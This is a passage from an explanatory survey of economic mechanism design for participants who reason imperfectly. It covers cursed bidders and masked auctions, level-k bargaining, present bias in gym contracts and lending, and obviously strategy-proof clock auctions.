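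### Withholding the item

Chen and colleagues rule out such losses by requiring ex-post budget balance, which they achieve with an operation called masking. The auctioneer raises each bidder's threshold to the lowest level at which the item would be worth at least what the bidder would expect on average from her own signal alone. If no such level exists, the bidder can't win. The winner therefore never overestimates the item, and the seller owes no transfers.

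In the wallet game, the auctioneer sells only if the loser has at least 50 dollars. Wallets with 90 and 70 dollars are still sold for 120, but wallets with 10 dollars and nothing are withheld. Both wallets contain at least 50 dollars a quarter of the time, and they then hold 150 dollars on average. Welfare is therefore 37.50 dollars per auction, compared with 100 if the auctioneer always sold them. Average revenue is 29.17 dollars, half of what the seller would earn by always selling and paying transfers.

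Masking seems too cautious. If the wallets hold 90 and 30 dollars, for example, selling to the richer bidder with transfers would earn the seller 60 dollars, but a masked auction withholds the wallets. One might hope to allow at least the sales whose revenue covers their transfers.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under a condition they call cursedness monotonicity, a deterministic and anonymous auction in which cursed bidders report their signals truthfully and cannot lose money is budget balanced only if it never pays the bidders. The condition requires that if a bidder with the highest signal overestimates the item's value, she would also overestimate it if the others' signals were lower. It holds when the value is the sum of independent signals, as in the wallet game, and when the value equals the highest signal.

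The wallet game shows why. Suppose fully cursed Alice can sometimes win when Bob has 30 dollars.

1. The seller then owes Alice 20 dollars whenever Bob has 30, even if she loses. If she has less than 30, only a sale to Bob can cover this payment, so Bob must win.
2. Bob can therefore win against any amount below 30 that Alice might have. If she has a dollars, the seller owes him 50 − a, whatever he has himself. Because the auction is anonymous, Alice has the same claim when Bob has a dollars.
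3. Now suppose Alice has nothing and Bob has 1 dollar. The seller owes Alice 49 dollars. Only Bob can win, and he can't pay more than the 1 dollar in the wallets.

The seller loses at least 48 dollars in this last case, so a single profitable sale with a transfer leads to losses elsewhere.

The generalised Vickrey auction is the standard way to maximise welfare when bidders are unbiased. It awards the item to the bidder who values it most, given all the reports, and charges her what the item would be worth to her at the lowest signal that would still have won. The theorem implies that the masked version of this auction creates the most welfare possible under all these requirements.

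The masking condition compares the item's worth with its average worth and doesn't depend on χ, so the auctioneer has to withhold the wallets just as often when χ is 0.01 as when it is 1. Chen and colleagues prove that the best achievable welfare never rises as χ increases, and they ask in their conclusion how the loss depends on χ. In the wallet game, the full welfare loss occurs as soon as χ is above 0.

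### From half the welfare to none

How much welfare remains after masking depends on how the signals combine. Suppose two dealers bid for a painting. Each dealer's signal is an offer from one customer, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars. Whoever gets the painting can sell it to the customer with the better offer, so it is worth the higher of the two signals.

A winner whose own customer offers 80 dollars has the better offer, so the painting is worth 80. If she is fully cursed, she still sees a 20 percent chance that the other customer offers more, and she values the painting at 82. If χ is 0.01, she overestimates it by 2 cents. Even that error would require a transfer, as would the error of every other winner whose signal is below 100. The probability of a sale is therefore zero. Welfare is zero for any χ above 0, compared with an average of 66.67 dollars when bidders are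 unbiased.

Chen and colleagues prove a better result for what they call concave-sum valuations. Each signal adds some amount to a total, and the item's value rises with that total, either in a straight line or less and less steeply. These valuations include the wallets, the earlier example in which the others' signals count half, and the square root of the sum of squared signals. For them, the masked auction achieves at least half of the best possible welfare in the limit as the number of bidders grows.

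The auctioneer can sell whenever the losers' signals contribute somewhat more than expected, and the item is then worth at least as much as usual. The main step uses the central limit theorem to show that the probability of this approaches one half as the number of bidders grows. A value function that flattens out helps, because the item's average value over all possible signals is then no higher than its value at the average signal total, so a cursed bidder is less likely to overestimate it.

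The limit is a poor guide to small auctions. The masked auction achieves 37.5 percent of the best possible welfare with two wallets, 35.4 percent with three, and only about 45 percent even with a hundred.

All these figures assume that the mechanism may not choose the winner at random or favour one bidder. Suppose the seller gives the painting to one of the two dealers at random, free of charge. Nobody can gain by lying, nobody loses money, and the seller pays nothing. The painting is worth the same to both dealers, so welfare is 66.67, the highest possible. Always giving it to the same dealer would work equally well. A free lottery also achieves the maximum welfare of 100 in the two-wallet example. The comparison below is for an item worth, to each bidder, their own signal plus half the other's, with both signals between 0 and 100.

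| Rule | Average welfare |
|---|---:|
| Always sell to the higher signal | 83.3 |
| Give the item away at random | 75.0 |
| Masked auction | 29.2 |

A seller who wants revenue won't hold a free lottery, and in other settings the bidders' values may differ enough that who gets the item matters greatly. But the masked auction is best for welfare only among deterministic and anonymous rules. Chen and colleagues chose these rules because they are optimal for unbiased bidders, but the lottery shows that they need not be optimal for cursed ones. They list randomised rules and rules that favour particular bidders as open questions.

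They also leave open what happens if the budget only has to balance on average. For two wallets, always selling and paying transfers meets that requirement, achieves full welfare and raises an average revenue of 58.33. This approach fails in some larger auctions, as the example with n bidders shows.

### If the seller misjudges χ

The seller has to know χ to set the payments. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers can estimate it accurately, citing the figure of 0.63 from the wallet experiment, and that a seller can correct the estimate by watching how bidders behave and what they earn. They also prove that if a bidder's true χ differs from the assumed one by ε, her expected gain from lying is at most ε times the item's highest possible value. For an error of 0.1 and wallets that together contain at most 200 dollars, that limit is 20 dollars. Their proof implies a tighter limit of 5 dollars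 in this case, because the other wallet can differ from its average by at most 50 dollars.

But the bound applies to what bidders think they can gain, and the auction protects only people who report honestly. Suppose the auctioneer always sells to whoever reports the higher amount and pays transfers based on χ = 0.63, but Bob is fully cursed and his wallet is empty. If he expects Alice to be honest, he will think his best report is about 13.50 dollars. If she has 10 dollars, he wins and pays 20 dollars for a prize worth 10. Had he been honest, he would have lost the auction and received 25.20 dollars.

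Overestimating χ, by contrast, can hurt the seller without making bidders lose money. Suppose Bob is unbiased and has 30 dollars. In the same auction, he earns more by losing than by winning, however much Alice has, so he does best to report an empty wallet.

A masked auction is safer in this respect. If Alice is honest, Bob can win only when she has at least 50 dollars, and in those cases he never overestimates the wallets' total, whatever his χ. He therefore has no reason to try to win at a price above that total. Misjudging χ can still lead to the wrong price. If the wallets hold 90 and 70 dollars, the winner should pay 120 dollars when χ is 1 but 127.40 when it is 0.63.

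A single χ probably cannot describe all the bidders in an auction. Cohen and Li compare the betting experiment described earlier with a second version, in which a player who bet received 0 instead of 1 if the opponent declined. Betting fell by 20 to 27 percentage points among players whose best choice took some reasoning to find. They find this broadly consistent with χ varying from person to person. They also note that the winner's curse fades among very experienced bidders, so an estimate of χ may go out of date. Bidders protected from losses may learn more slowly, since they have fewer losses to learn from.

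*Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse* (Louis, 2025) reports a simpler experiment that shows how differently people can reason. Participants could accept or reject a barrel of ten apples, which was equally likely to be good (all ten apples good) or bad (at least one bad apple). The participant and a computer each drew an apple, looked at it and put it back. The computer chose first and accepted the barrel only if its apple was good, so the participant could get the barrel only if the computer had drawn a bad apple. Since a bad apple proved that the barrel was bad, the right choice was always to reject it.

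About a third of participants rejected the barrel when they saw the computer reject it first, but not when they had to decide at the same time as the computer. The others split evenly between people who were right in both cases and people who followed their own apple in both. Louis then let participants pay a small amount to see the computer's choice before making their own. From their decisions, he concluded that the first group understood that the computer's choice revealed something about its apple, but had trouble thinking through a situation that had not yet happened. Only those who always followed their own apple seemed truly cursed. When Louis fitted models of reasoning to the same data, he classified a majority as cursed and between a quarter and a third as failing only at hypothetical thinking.

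*Hypothetical thinking and the winner's curse* (Moser, 2019) likewise attributes much of the problem to hypothetical thinking, based on an experiment with the wallet game. However, about a third of Louis's participants avoided both errors, and an auction that assumes every bidder has the same χ above 0 would give people like them reasons to misreport.

The auction's format might also change how strongly bidders make the mistake. The 0.63 figure comes from people who named prices in dollars. In this auction, bidders would report what is in their wallets and learn that the auctioneer uses both reports to calculate what the wallets contain. That explanation, or an offer of money for losing, could draw attention to the connection that cursed bidders overlook. If so, the χ that a seller measured in an ordinary auction would be too high for this one.

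### When the seller doesn't know how bidders use information

The seller must also know exactly how each bidder's value depends on everyone's signals in order to calculate the payments and tell when to withhold the item. This assumption is reasonable for wallets but less so for a house, where one buyer may care about the local schools and another only about the plumbing.

Eden, Goldner and Zheng (2021) drop this assumption in *Private Interdependent Valuations*, but only for unbiased bidders. They first show that no deterministic auction can then guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible welfare. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a signal of 1, and both value the item at the product of their signals. A deterministic auction that sells the item must pick one of them, say Alice.

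Now suppose that Bob's signal is 0 and that he values the item at 0.5 plus his own signal. Alice values it at 0, so the auctioneer has to sell to Bob to create any welfare, and can't charge him more than 0.5. In the first situation, Bob could therefore pretend to be in the second one and get an item worth 1 for at most 0.5. An auction that guarantees welfare in both situations therefore can't make honesty his best strategy.

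Randomised auctions can do better if a favourable signal adds less to the item's value when the other signals are already favourable. This condition holds when the value is the sum of the signals or the highest signal. For such values, Eden and colleagues construct a randomised auction whose welfare is within a factor of order (log n)² of the best possible, where n is the number of bidders. They also show that, without this condition, a randomised auction can guarantee at least 1/(2(k + 1)) of the best possible welfare if each bidder's value depends on at most k of the others' signals.

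*Constant Approximation for Private Interdependent Valuations* (2023) improves on this for a class of values described by a single number d. It guarantees a fraction on the order of 1/d regardless of the number of bidders, and a version of the result covers several identical items when each bidder wants only one.

These auctions rely on bidders valuing the item correctly once all the signals are taken into account. A cursed bidder doesn't, and a seller who knows neither the bidder's χ nor how she uses information can't tell how far her perceived value is from the true one.

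## Lenders and sellers who profit from the mistake

A seller who doesn't mind if bidders lose money has an easier task than one who protects them. She can run an ordinary second-price auction and keep whatever the bidders' mistake adds to the price.

### What cursed bidders add to the price

Suppose again that an auctioneer sells several participants' wallets together, each containing between 0 and 100 dollars. The table shows the average revenue.

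| Wallets | Average contents | Rational bidders | χ = 0.63 | Fully cursed bidders |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | $100 | $66.67 | $77.17 | $83.33 |
| 4 | $200 | $180.00 | $198.90 | $210.00 |
| 10 | $500 | $490.91 | $516.68 | $531.82 |

With ten wallets, a rational bidder imagines that she has tied for the highest bid and accounts for the eight people who would then have less than she does. A cursed bidder skips some or all of this correction.

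Eyster and Rabin prove that revenue rises with χ if there are at least three bidders and the estimates they form from their own signals are symmetrically distributed. Even without symmetry, the seller earns more from cursed bidders than from rational ones in any auction large enough for cursed bidders to lose money on average, because rational bidders never do.

With only two bidders, cursedness can lower the seller's average revenue. When the prize is the smaller of the amounts in two wallets, fully cursed bidders bid less than rational ones, and average revenue falls from $33.33 to $25. With three bidders and a prize equal to the smallest of three amounts, cursedness raises average revenue from $25 to $26.67.

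Cursed bidders also give the seller a reason to withhold information. If she opened all the wallets before the auction, everyone would bid the exact total. With ten wallets, this would raise her average revenue from rational bidders by about 9 dollars, in line with a well-known result that honest disclosure raises revenue. But it would lower it by about 32 dollars if the bidders were fully cursed. Eyster and Rabin point out that the usual result fails whenever bidders lose money on average, because disclosure would end their losses.

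### Rational bidders can face a winner's curse too

Chen and colleagues misread *Countering the Winner's Curse* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2018) when they cite it as work that exploits biased bidders for revenue and describe its bidders as fully cursed. The paper assumes rational bidders who understand how their rivals' bids depend on the rivals' signals, so they know that winning is bad news and bid less. Economists use "winner's curse" both for this bad news and for the losses of people who ignore it, which may explain the confusion.

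Bergemann and colleagues study items worth the highest of the bidders' signals, like the two dealers' painting, which is worth the higher of two customers' offers, each between 0 and 100 dollars. A rational dealer bids only her own customer's offer, so a second-price auction raises 33.33 dollars on average. The seller would earn more by setting a price of 50 dollars and choosing a buyer at random. Even a dealer whose own customer offers nothing would accept, since the other customer offers 50 dollars on average and both dealers accept whatever their own customers offer.

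Fully cursed dealers would also pay 50 dollars, but a second-price auction would raise 58.33 from them. The seller therefore earns more from the fixed price if χ is below 2/3 and more from the auction if it is above.

Bergemann and colleagues also describe a scheme that earns more than a single price when bidders are rational. Each dealer expresses high or low interest, and the seller keeps the painting if both express low interest. Otherwise she offers it to one of them at random, at a high price if the other dealer expressed high interest and at a low price if not. With prices of 66.67 and 33.33 dollars, she earns 51.85 dollars on average. A dealer whose customer has made a poor offer accepts the high price because he infers from it that his rival's customer has made a good one. They call this a "winner's blessing". A fully cursed dealer would not make this inference, so he would value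 the painting at no more than 56 dollars and refuse. Their best mechanism goes further and favours bidders with lower signals.

### Outcomes that rational players would refuse

Misperception can raise prices, and it may also let a designer carry out plans that would fail with rational players. Suppose a designer wants each combination of the players' private information to lead to a particular outcome. If the players are rational, the plan must be incentive compatible. Otherwise, some player could get an outcome they prefer by acting as if they had different information. Cursed players may not notice this opportunity.

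*Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* proves this with a two-player game, which could describe two companies with neighbouring plots of land. Each plot is equally likely to be good, worth 1, or bad, worth −1, and each company knows the value of its own plot. A company that stays out gets 0. A company that drills gets the value of its own plot, plus three times the value of its neighbour's plot if the neighbour stays out.

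The designer wants companies with good plots to drill and those with bad plots to stay out. If a company and its neighbour both have good plots, both drill and the company gets 1. If the company's plot is good but its neighbour's is bad, the neighbour stays out and the company gets 1 − 3 = −2. A company with a good plot therefore loses 0.5 on average by drilling, so a rational company would stay out.

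A fully cursed company also expects its neighbour to stay out half the time, but believes this is unrelated to the quality of the neighbour's plot. It therefore thinks the extra land would be worth 0 on average, expects to gain 1, and drills. The same happens for any χ above 1/3. The designer gets an outcome impossible with rational players, but only because companies with good plots misjudge what drilling will bring them, and they would be better off if nobody ever drilled.

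This extra freedom exists only when values are interdependent, and few models of imperfect reasoning allow it. The paper's main theorem covers designers who require a single outcome for each combination of private information. For them, incentive compatibility remains necessary under any theory of behaviour that meets a mild condition. The condition is that, whatever a player knows, the theory allows at least one way for the game to go in which she wouldn't gain by acting as if she knew something else. Cursed equilibrium fails this condition, as does a model in which people believe that others share their tastes. If at least three players fully believe this, a designer can achieve any outcome, given some conditions on their preferences.

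### Traders who think one or two steps ahead

Level-k models meet the condition if they allow more than one level of reasoning. A level-1 player chooses the best response to opponents who act by instinct, often modelled as choosing at random. A level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 opponents, and so on. In experiments, most people seem to reason at the lowest two or three levels.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) applies this to a buyer and a seller bargaining over one item. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The buyer names a bid and the seller names an asking price. If the bid is at least the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. A level-1 buyer bids two-thirds of her value, and a level-1 seller asks for $33.33 plus two-thirds of his cost.

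| Traders | Lead of value over cost needed for a trade | Average gain per pair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both level 1 | $50 | $8.33 |
| In equilibrium | $25 | $14.06 |
| Both level 2 | about $17 | about $15.30 |
| If every worthwhile trade took place | $0 | $16.67 |

Level-1 traders bargain too hard and miss many worthwhile trades. Level-2 traders expect an aggressive partner and concede more than they need to, so they do better than rational traders would.

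Instead of running this auction, a designer could ask traders for their true value and cost, then carry out the equilibrium trades. Level-1 traders would report honestly because the random reports they expect happen to match the true distribution. Level-2 traders would also report honestly. The average gain would be 14.06 dollars in both cases, which is more than level-1 traders get in the auction but less than level-2 traders get. With rational traders, the two mechanisms would produce the same result.

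Crawford calls the use of such mistakes "tacit exploitation of predictably incorrect beliefs". He considers it benign because it serves the traders and does not actively mislead them. His view holds in this example, where a level-2 buyer bids 2.78 dollars more than in equilibrium and a level-2 seller asks for 2.78 less. Pairs that would trade in equilibrium therefore still trade at the same price, except near the ends of the range, and more pairs trade.

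This works only if the designer can predict the traders' levels. In *Level-k Mechanism Design*, de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2016) require a mechanism to give the same outcome for every combination of levels, and assume that levels 1 and 2 are both possible. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents. Because the mechanism must produce the intended outcome against them too, she predicts the outcome correctly even if she is wrong about how her opponents think. If she would prefer the outcome intended for someone with different information, she will act like that person and the mechanism will fail. So incentive compatibility is as necessary as it is with rational players, even if the designer could choose what level-1 players believe about other people's instincts.

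A designer can avoid this limit by letting the outcome depend on how deeply people reason. Kneeland's *Mechanism design with level-k types* shows that every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller can then be completed, which is impossible with rational traders under standard conditions. De Clippel and colleagues object that depth of reasoning is unrelated to what people want, so it is a poor reason to treat them differently. Crawford replies that there is little precedent for how to treat levels of reasoning, and that designers seldom have to treat people with different private information equally.

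### Paying for a gym and not going

Profits from present bias are easier to observe, because many companies sell things that people plan to use later. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for about three years. At two of the clubs, members could pay $70 to $85 a month for unlimited visits, ten times the monthly fee for a year, or $100 for a ten-visit pass. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled, while the annual contract expired.

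Members who paid more than 70 dollars a month came 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over 17 dollars per visit, although with the pass each visit would have cost 10. Eighty percent would have saved money by paying per visit. Over their membership, they paid about 1,400 dollars on average and could have saved about 600.

Members' expectations help explain this. They predicted 9.5 visits a month but made only 4.17. At 9.5 visits, an 85-dollar fee comes to 8.95 dollars per visit, less than the price of a visit with the pass. Members also waited an average of 2.31 full months between their last visit and the end of their contract, which cost those who paid the full fee about 160 to 195 dollars.

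A sophisticated member might choose a flat fee on purpose, because having to pay 10 dollars at the door would make her even less likely to exercise. That could explain why people avoid the pass, but not why they overestimate their visits or cancel late. Forgetfulness could explain late cancellation but not the choice of contract. Pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings, but not the overestimates. DellaVigna and Malmendier favour overconfidence, either about future self-control or about how easy it will become to find the time. They cannot separate the two with their data, and only overconfidence about self-control involves present bias.

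New members at another gym were just as optimistic in a later experiment, according to Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym*. The 836 participants predicted an average of three visits a week, but after eight weeks they averaged one. Some were offered a $30 or $60 gift card for going nine times in six weeks, but the offer made no significant difference.

### Why competition may not protect borrowers

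Competition does not necessarily solve this problem. Customers choose the loan that looks cheapest, but naive borrowers misjudge which loan is actually cheapest, so a lender who overcharges can keep them even when a rival charges less.

Suppose lenders can raise money without paying interest, and a naive borrower has β = 0.7. A lender offers her 100 dollars, to be repaid with 71 dollars after one month or 100 after two. When she signs, she plans to pay the 71. A month later, paying 100 dollars in another month feels like paying 70 now, which is less than 71, so she waits and pays the 100.

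The lender only breaks even. A rival who asks for 100 dollars back also breaks even, but his loan looks 29 dollars more expensive to the borrower. Nobody can offer early repayment for less than 70, because she would then accept it and the lender would lose money. Competition has eliminated the lenders' profit and lowered the price of an option she never uses. If she borrows to buy something worth 90 dollars to her, she loses 10 dollars. Lenders have little reason to warn her, since they would earn nothing from a plain loan either.

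Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi showed in 2010 that competing lenders offer contracts of this kind, with good terms for early repayment and a penalty for delay. Judged by their own long-run preferences, borrowers take on too much debt and repay it too late. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, obtain similar contracts from a model in which the borrower's patience varies randomly between periods. She plans for every possibility and keeps to her plans. Her only mistake is to overestimate how often she will be patient. Lenders know the true odds because they have seen many similar customers.

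This difference changes how borrowers are harmed. Competing lenders design their contracts for the patient person the borrower expects to be, who is happy to postpone spending. Chatterjee and Garrett therefore find that borrowers often spend too late by the standard of their true preferences, whereas Heidhues and Kőszegi find that they spend too early. A rule that discourages borrowing could help in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model but do harm in Chatterjee and Garrett's. In a 2021 model by Gottlieb and Zhang, the timing of a naive borrower's spending becomes nearly efficient as the contract gets longer, but in Chatterjee and Garrett's model the inefficiency remains.

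Penalties also appear when borrowers predict their patience correctly. A lender who can't observe patience has to make the impatient option less attractive, because otherwise giving patient borrowers better terms would cost too much. In that case, a regulator who knows no more than the lenders cannot make borrowers better off. A penalty for late repayment is therefore weak evidence of exploitation. Its size may be more informative, because Chatterjee and Garrett suggest that penalties can be smaller when borrowers' beliefs are correct and their patience takes many values.

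### Can anyone rely on other people's mistakes?

Customers may learn, and then a business built on their mistakes would lose its profits. Bidders in the wallet experiment did become less cursed with practice, but a contract that renews automatically lets a company keep customers who already know that they don't use what they pay for. In the gym study, average attendance among members with annual contracts was 27 percent higher in the second year than in the first, partly because those who rarely came let their contracts expire. Under monthly contracts, which renewed automatically, average attendance fell over time, as people who had stopped coming went on paying. Members with monthly contracts were 17 percent more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year, although they paid extra for the right to leave at any time.

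People may also get no chance to learn, because, as Crawford points out, a new mechanism often has to work the first time and creates a game that nobody has played before. Borrowers may have experience and still not learn from it. A completely naive borrower is certain that she will be patient, so every lapse contradicts her belief and might make her reconsider it. The borrower in Chatterjee and Garrett's model always saw some chance of being impatient, so a single lapse doesn't show her that she has the odds wrong.

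Designers can misjudge a bias too. De Clippel and colleagues describe an "exotic auction" from earlier work by Crawford and others, which can raise any amount of revenue if both bidders reason at odd-numbered levels but raises nothing otherwise. For cursed bidders, Eyster and Rabin's estimates of χ from a series of first-price auctions with four to seven bidders ranged from 0.38 to 0.89. A seller of the dealers' painting would earn about 43 dollars from a second-price auction at the lower estimate and 56 at the higher one, compared with 50 from a fixed price at any χ.

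Crawford similarly concludes that in bargaining, a fixed price is generally best if the designer can't observe traders' levels and wants honest reports from all of them. When values and costs are evenly spread, a price of $50 produces an average gain of $12.50, not far below the $14.06 from the equilibrium trades. Small errors elsewhere in the model may matter less. *Continuous level-k mechanism design* (de Clippel, Saran and Serrano, 2023) shows that protecting a mechanism against such errors is very demanding with rational players but requires almost nothing extra with level-k players.

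The hardest objection is that agreement proves little when people misjudge what they are agreeing to. The gym members, the borrower and the drilling companies all accepted their terms freely and expected to gain. A defender of these arrangements has to show that people gain by true utility, as Crawford can for his level-2 traders. For a gym membership, this means comparing how often members expect to come with how often they do. A club that records every visit can make that comparison, and it could tell new members how often people like them come.

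## Ascending auctions: asking less reasoning of bidders

A designer who wants to correct or exploit a bias has to estimate it. Another approach, which requires no estimate of β or χ, is to choose rules under which people are less likely to make mistakes.

Rules that require less reasoning would be useful even in the second-price auction with private values, where cursedness does no harm and honest bidding is a dominant strategy. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li 2024) describes a 1987 experiment in which John Kagel and colleagues told participants what a prize was worth to them and had them bid in 30 auctions. If everyone bids honestly, the price equals the second-highest value. In sealed second-price auctions, the price matched that value at most 20 percent of the time and was still far off after 30 rounds. In ascending auctions, where the price rises until only one bidder is left, it matched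 76 percent of the time.

People misreport in other settings too. The clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs advises applicants to rank jobs in their true order of preference, which is almost always best for them. Of the applicants surveyed, 17 percent said they had not done so.

### Comparing the worst case with the best

The painting from the first example is worth 90 dollars to Ann, 70 to Ben and 40 to Cara. In an ascending clock auction, a displayed price rises steadily and each bidder decides when to leave for good. Cara leaves at 40 and Ben at 70, so Ann wins and pays 70, as in the sealed auction. In theory, choosing when to leave is the same decision as choosing a bid.

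Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, gives a precise account of why the clock auction is easier. A strategy is obviously dominant if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any other strategy, considering everything that could still happen from the first point where the two strategies call for different actions. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy.

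Suppose the clock shows 60 and Ann is deciding whether to leave now or stay until 90. Leaving gives her zero, and the worst that can happen if she stays is that somebody outlasts her, which also gives her zero. Once the price has passed 90, leaving gives her zero, while staying gives her either zero or a loss. Staying until 90 is therefore obviously dominant.

The sealed auction fails the same test. The worst outcome of bidding 90 is losing, which is worth zero. The best outcome of bidding 100 is winning against low bids, and if the next-highest bid is 10, Ann gains 80. To see that 90 is the better bid, she has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid, as in the proof that honesty is a dominant strategy. Someone who doesn't separate these cases may notice only that higher bids win more often.

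Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly the ones that a person can recognise as dominant without contingent reasoning. Such a person knows what each action could lead to, but not which outcomes go with the same move by an opponent. Suppose "left" pays 4 or 2 and "right" pays 3 or 1, depending on an opponent's hidden move. If left pays 4 when right would pay 3, and 2 when right would pay 1, left is always better. If left pays 4 when right would pay 1, and 2 when right would pay 3, it isn't. This person can't tell the two games apart, so he can't see that left is dominant in the first.

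### Promises a bidder can check

A sealed auction also requires bidders to trust the auctioneer. An auctioneer who has seen Ann's bid of 90 could invent a rival bid of 89, and if she expects this, she should bid less than 90. In a clock auction, he doesn't know her limit while she is still bidding, so her best plan stays the same even if some of her rivals are invented. Li proves more generally that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can produce exactly the outcomes an auctioneer can achieve by making each participant only promises that the participant could catch him breaking.

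This was useful in the American spectrum auction of 2017, part of which paid television stations to give up their broadcasting rights. The government's software had to decide which stations could share a channel, a hard problem with up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million possible conflicts. Most stations could not have checked the results. But each station received a series of falling offers and could quit at any time and stay on the air, so it only had to keep accepting until the offer fell below the value it placed on its rights.

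Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms also offer some protection against collusion. In the auction that protects cursed bidders from losses, Alice and Bob could both gain by reporting empty wallets. Li shows that in an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, no group can deviate together to make every member better off. The first member to deviate can't gain, because obvious dominance means that the best she could get by deviating is no better than the worst she could get by being honest. The result doesn't cover private payments between bidders afterwards.

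### How much the clock helps

Li tested the idea in a laboratory with three pairs of mechanisms. The two mechanisms in each pair should lead to the same outcome, but only one was obviously strategy-proof. In all three pairs, participants played the dominant strategy significantly more often under the obviously strategy-proof mechanism, and the difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

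*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with language models, using results from this and other auction experiments. It reports that participants in Li's auctions played the dominant strategy about 50 percent of the time with sealed bids and 67 percent with a clock. The second-highest bid missed the second-highest value by 9.3 percent of the average value with sealed bids and by 3.5 percent with a clock. The clock therefore prevented many mistakes, but about a third of choices still departed from the dominant strategy.

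Part of the improvement may come from how people picture the auction. In a 2022 experiment, Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch described a sealed second-price auction to participants as a clock auction that would automatically remove bidders when the price reached their bids. Participants bid more truthfully, although the rules were the same and the auction was still not obviously strategy-proof. A seller who can't gather bidders for a live auction could try this description at almost no cost.

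### The price of simplicity

For a single item, the clock auction produces the same result as the sealed auction, so the designer loses nothing by using it. In more complicated problems, requiring obvious strategy-proofness can lead to much worse results.

*Obvious Strategyproofness Needs Monitoring for Good Approximations* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2017) considers a planner who assigns jobs to machines and wants all the work done as soon as possible. Only a machine's owner knows its speed. Ordinary strategy-proof mechanisms can get arbitrarily close to the shortest possible time. But if speeds can take any value and owners must not lose money, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee better than twice that time.

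The proof uses two machines and two identical jobs. Suppose the planner first asks the owner of a fast machine about its speed. If he answers honestly and the other machine is also fast, each owner gets one job at a low payment. If he claims his machine is slow and the other machine is slow, each gets one job at a high payment. The best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty, so honesty isn't obviously dominant.

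With more machines, the loss can be much larger. *On the approximation guarantee of obviously strategyproof mechanisms* (Ferraioli, Meier and colleagues, 2018) studies identical jobs and n machines. If each machine can have only two possible speeds, the planner can still achieve the shortest time. With three possible speeds, the best guarantee is about √n times the shortest time, or about 10 times for 100 machines. The planner achieves this by running a descending auction to find the slowest machines and then an ascending one to find the fastest. Auctions that move in only one direction guarantee no better than n times the shortest time, or 100 times for 100 machines.

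The loss is just as stark when a community chooses where to build something. Suppose five households live along a road, one at kilometre 0 and four at kilometre 1, and they want a clinic that minimises the total distance to their homes. Building it at the median of the reported locations is strategy-proof and always gives the lowest total, here 1 kilometre. But this rule isn't obviously strategy-proof. The household at kilometre 0 could report honestly and get a distant clinic if the others live far away, or claim to live at kilometre 1 and get a clinic next door if the others all live at kilometre 0.

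Ferraioli and Ventre prove that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism for n households can guarantee a total distance below n − 1 times the minimum, even with payments. Letting one household decide for everyone achieves this bound. If the household at kilometre 0 decides, the total is 4 kilometres, four times the minimum.

They also show that monitoring can remove the loss. In the scheduling problem, the planner pays each owner exactly the cost he reports. An owner who exaggerates must keep his machine occupied for as long as he claimed, so he gains nothing, and one who understates loses money. An honest owner always makes zero profit, so honesty is obviously dominant however the planner assigns the jobs. But exaggerating also earns him zero, so he has no positive reason to be honest. The planner must also be able to verify how long the work takes. For the clinic, monitoring helps only if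 the designer can also use payments.

Sellers of several items face a similar loss. The extension of Vickrey's auction to many items achieves the highest possible welfare if bidders are honest. Ron and Schoepflin (2025), in *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, report that, for m items and n bidders, a deterministic obviously strategy-proof mechanism can't guarantee more than 1/min(m, n) of that welfare, even if the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values. With 20 items and 50 bidders, the limit is 5 percent, which the seller can achieve by auctioning all the items as one lot.

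The first bidder has to act before the seller knows anything about the others, so Ron and Schoepflin use a random sample of bidders to set a price for each item. This guarantees a quarter of the best possible welfare on average, or about 37 percent if each bidder wants only one item. No randomised mechanism of this kind can guarantee more than 87.5 percent. The random choice doesn't make the auction harder to understand, because honesty is an obviously dominant strategy whichever bidders are sampled.

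Ferraioli, Penna and Ventre (2020) prove in *Two-way Greedy* that when a mechanism only has to choose which participants to accept, obviously strategy-proof mechanisms correspond to greedy algorithms. These algorithms accept the best candidates one at a time, reject the worst one at a time, or combine the two. They are fast, but the mechanisms are limited because the algorithms commit to early choices that may turn out to be wrong.

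All these comparisons assume that people play the more complicated mechanism perfectly. If many of them misreport, as they did in the sealed auctions, the mechanism's results could be far from the optimum. The bounds don't measure that loss, so they can't show which mechanism would work better in practice.

A simple mechanism may also not be in the designer's interest. Li mentions a critique by Jiangtao Li and Piotr Dworczak, who point out that a designer facing unsophisticated participants might gain more from a complex mechanism that confuses them. The case for a simple mechanism is strongest when the designer wants the participants to do well.

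### What a clock reveals about common values

The clock helps Ann because she knows what the painting is worth to her. In the wallet game, Alice has 30 dollars in her wallet and doesn't know how much Bob has. In equilibrium she would stay until the price reaches 60. But if she stays at 50, Bob might have an empty wallet and leave at 55, and she would pay 55 dollars for a prize worth 30. Leaving at 50 would give her zero, so her equilibrium plan isn't obviously dominant.

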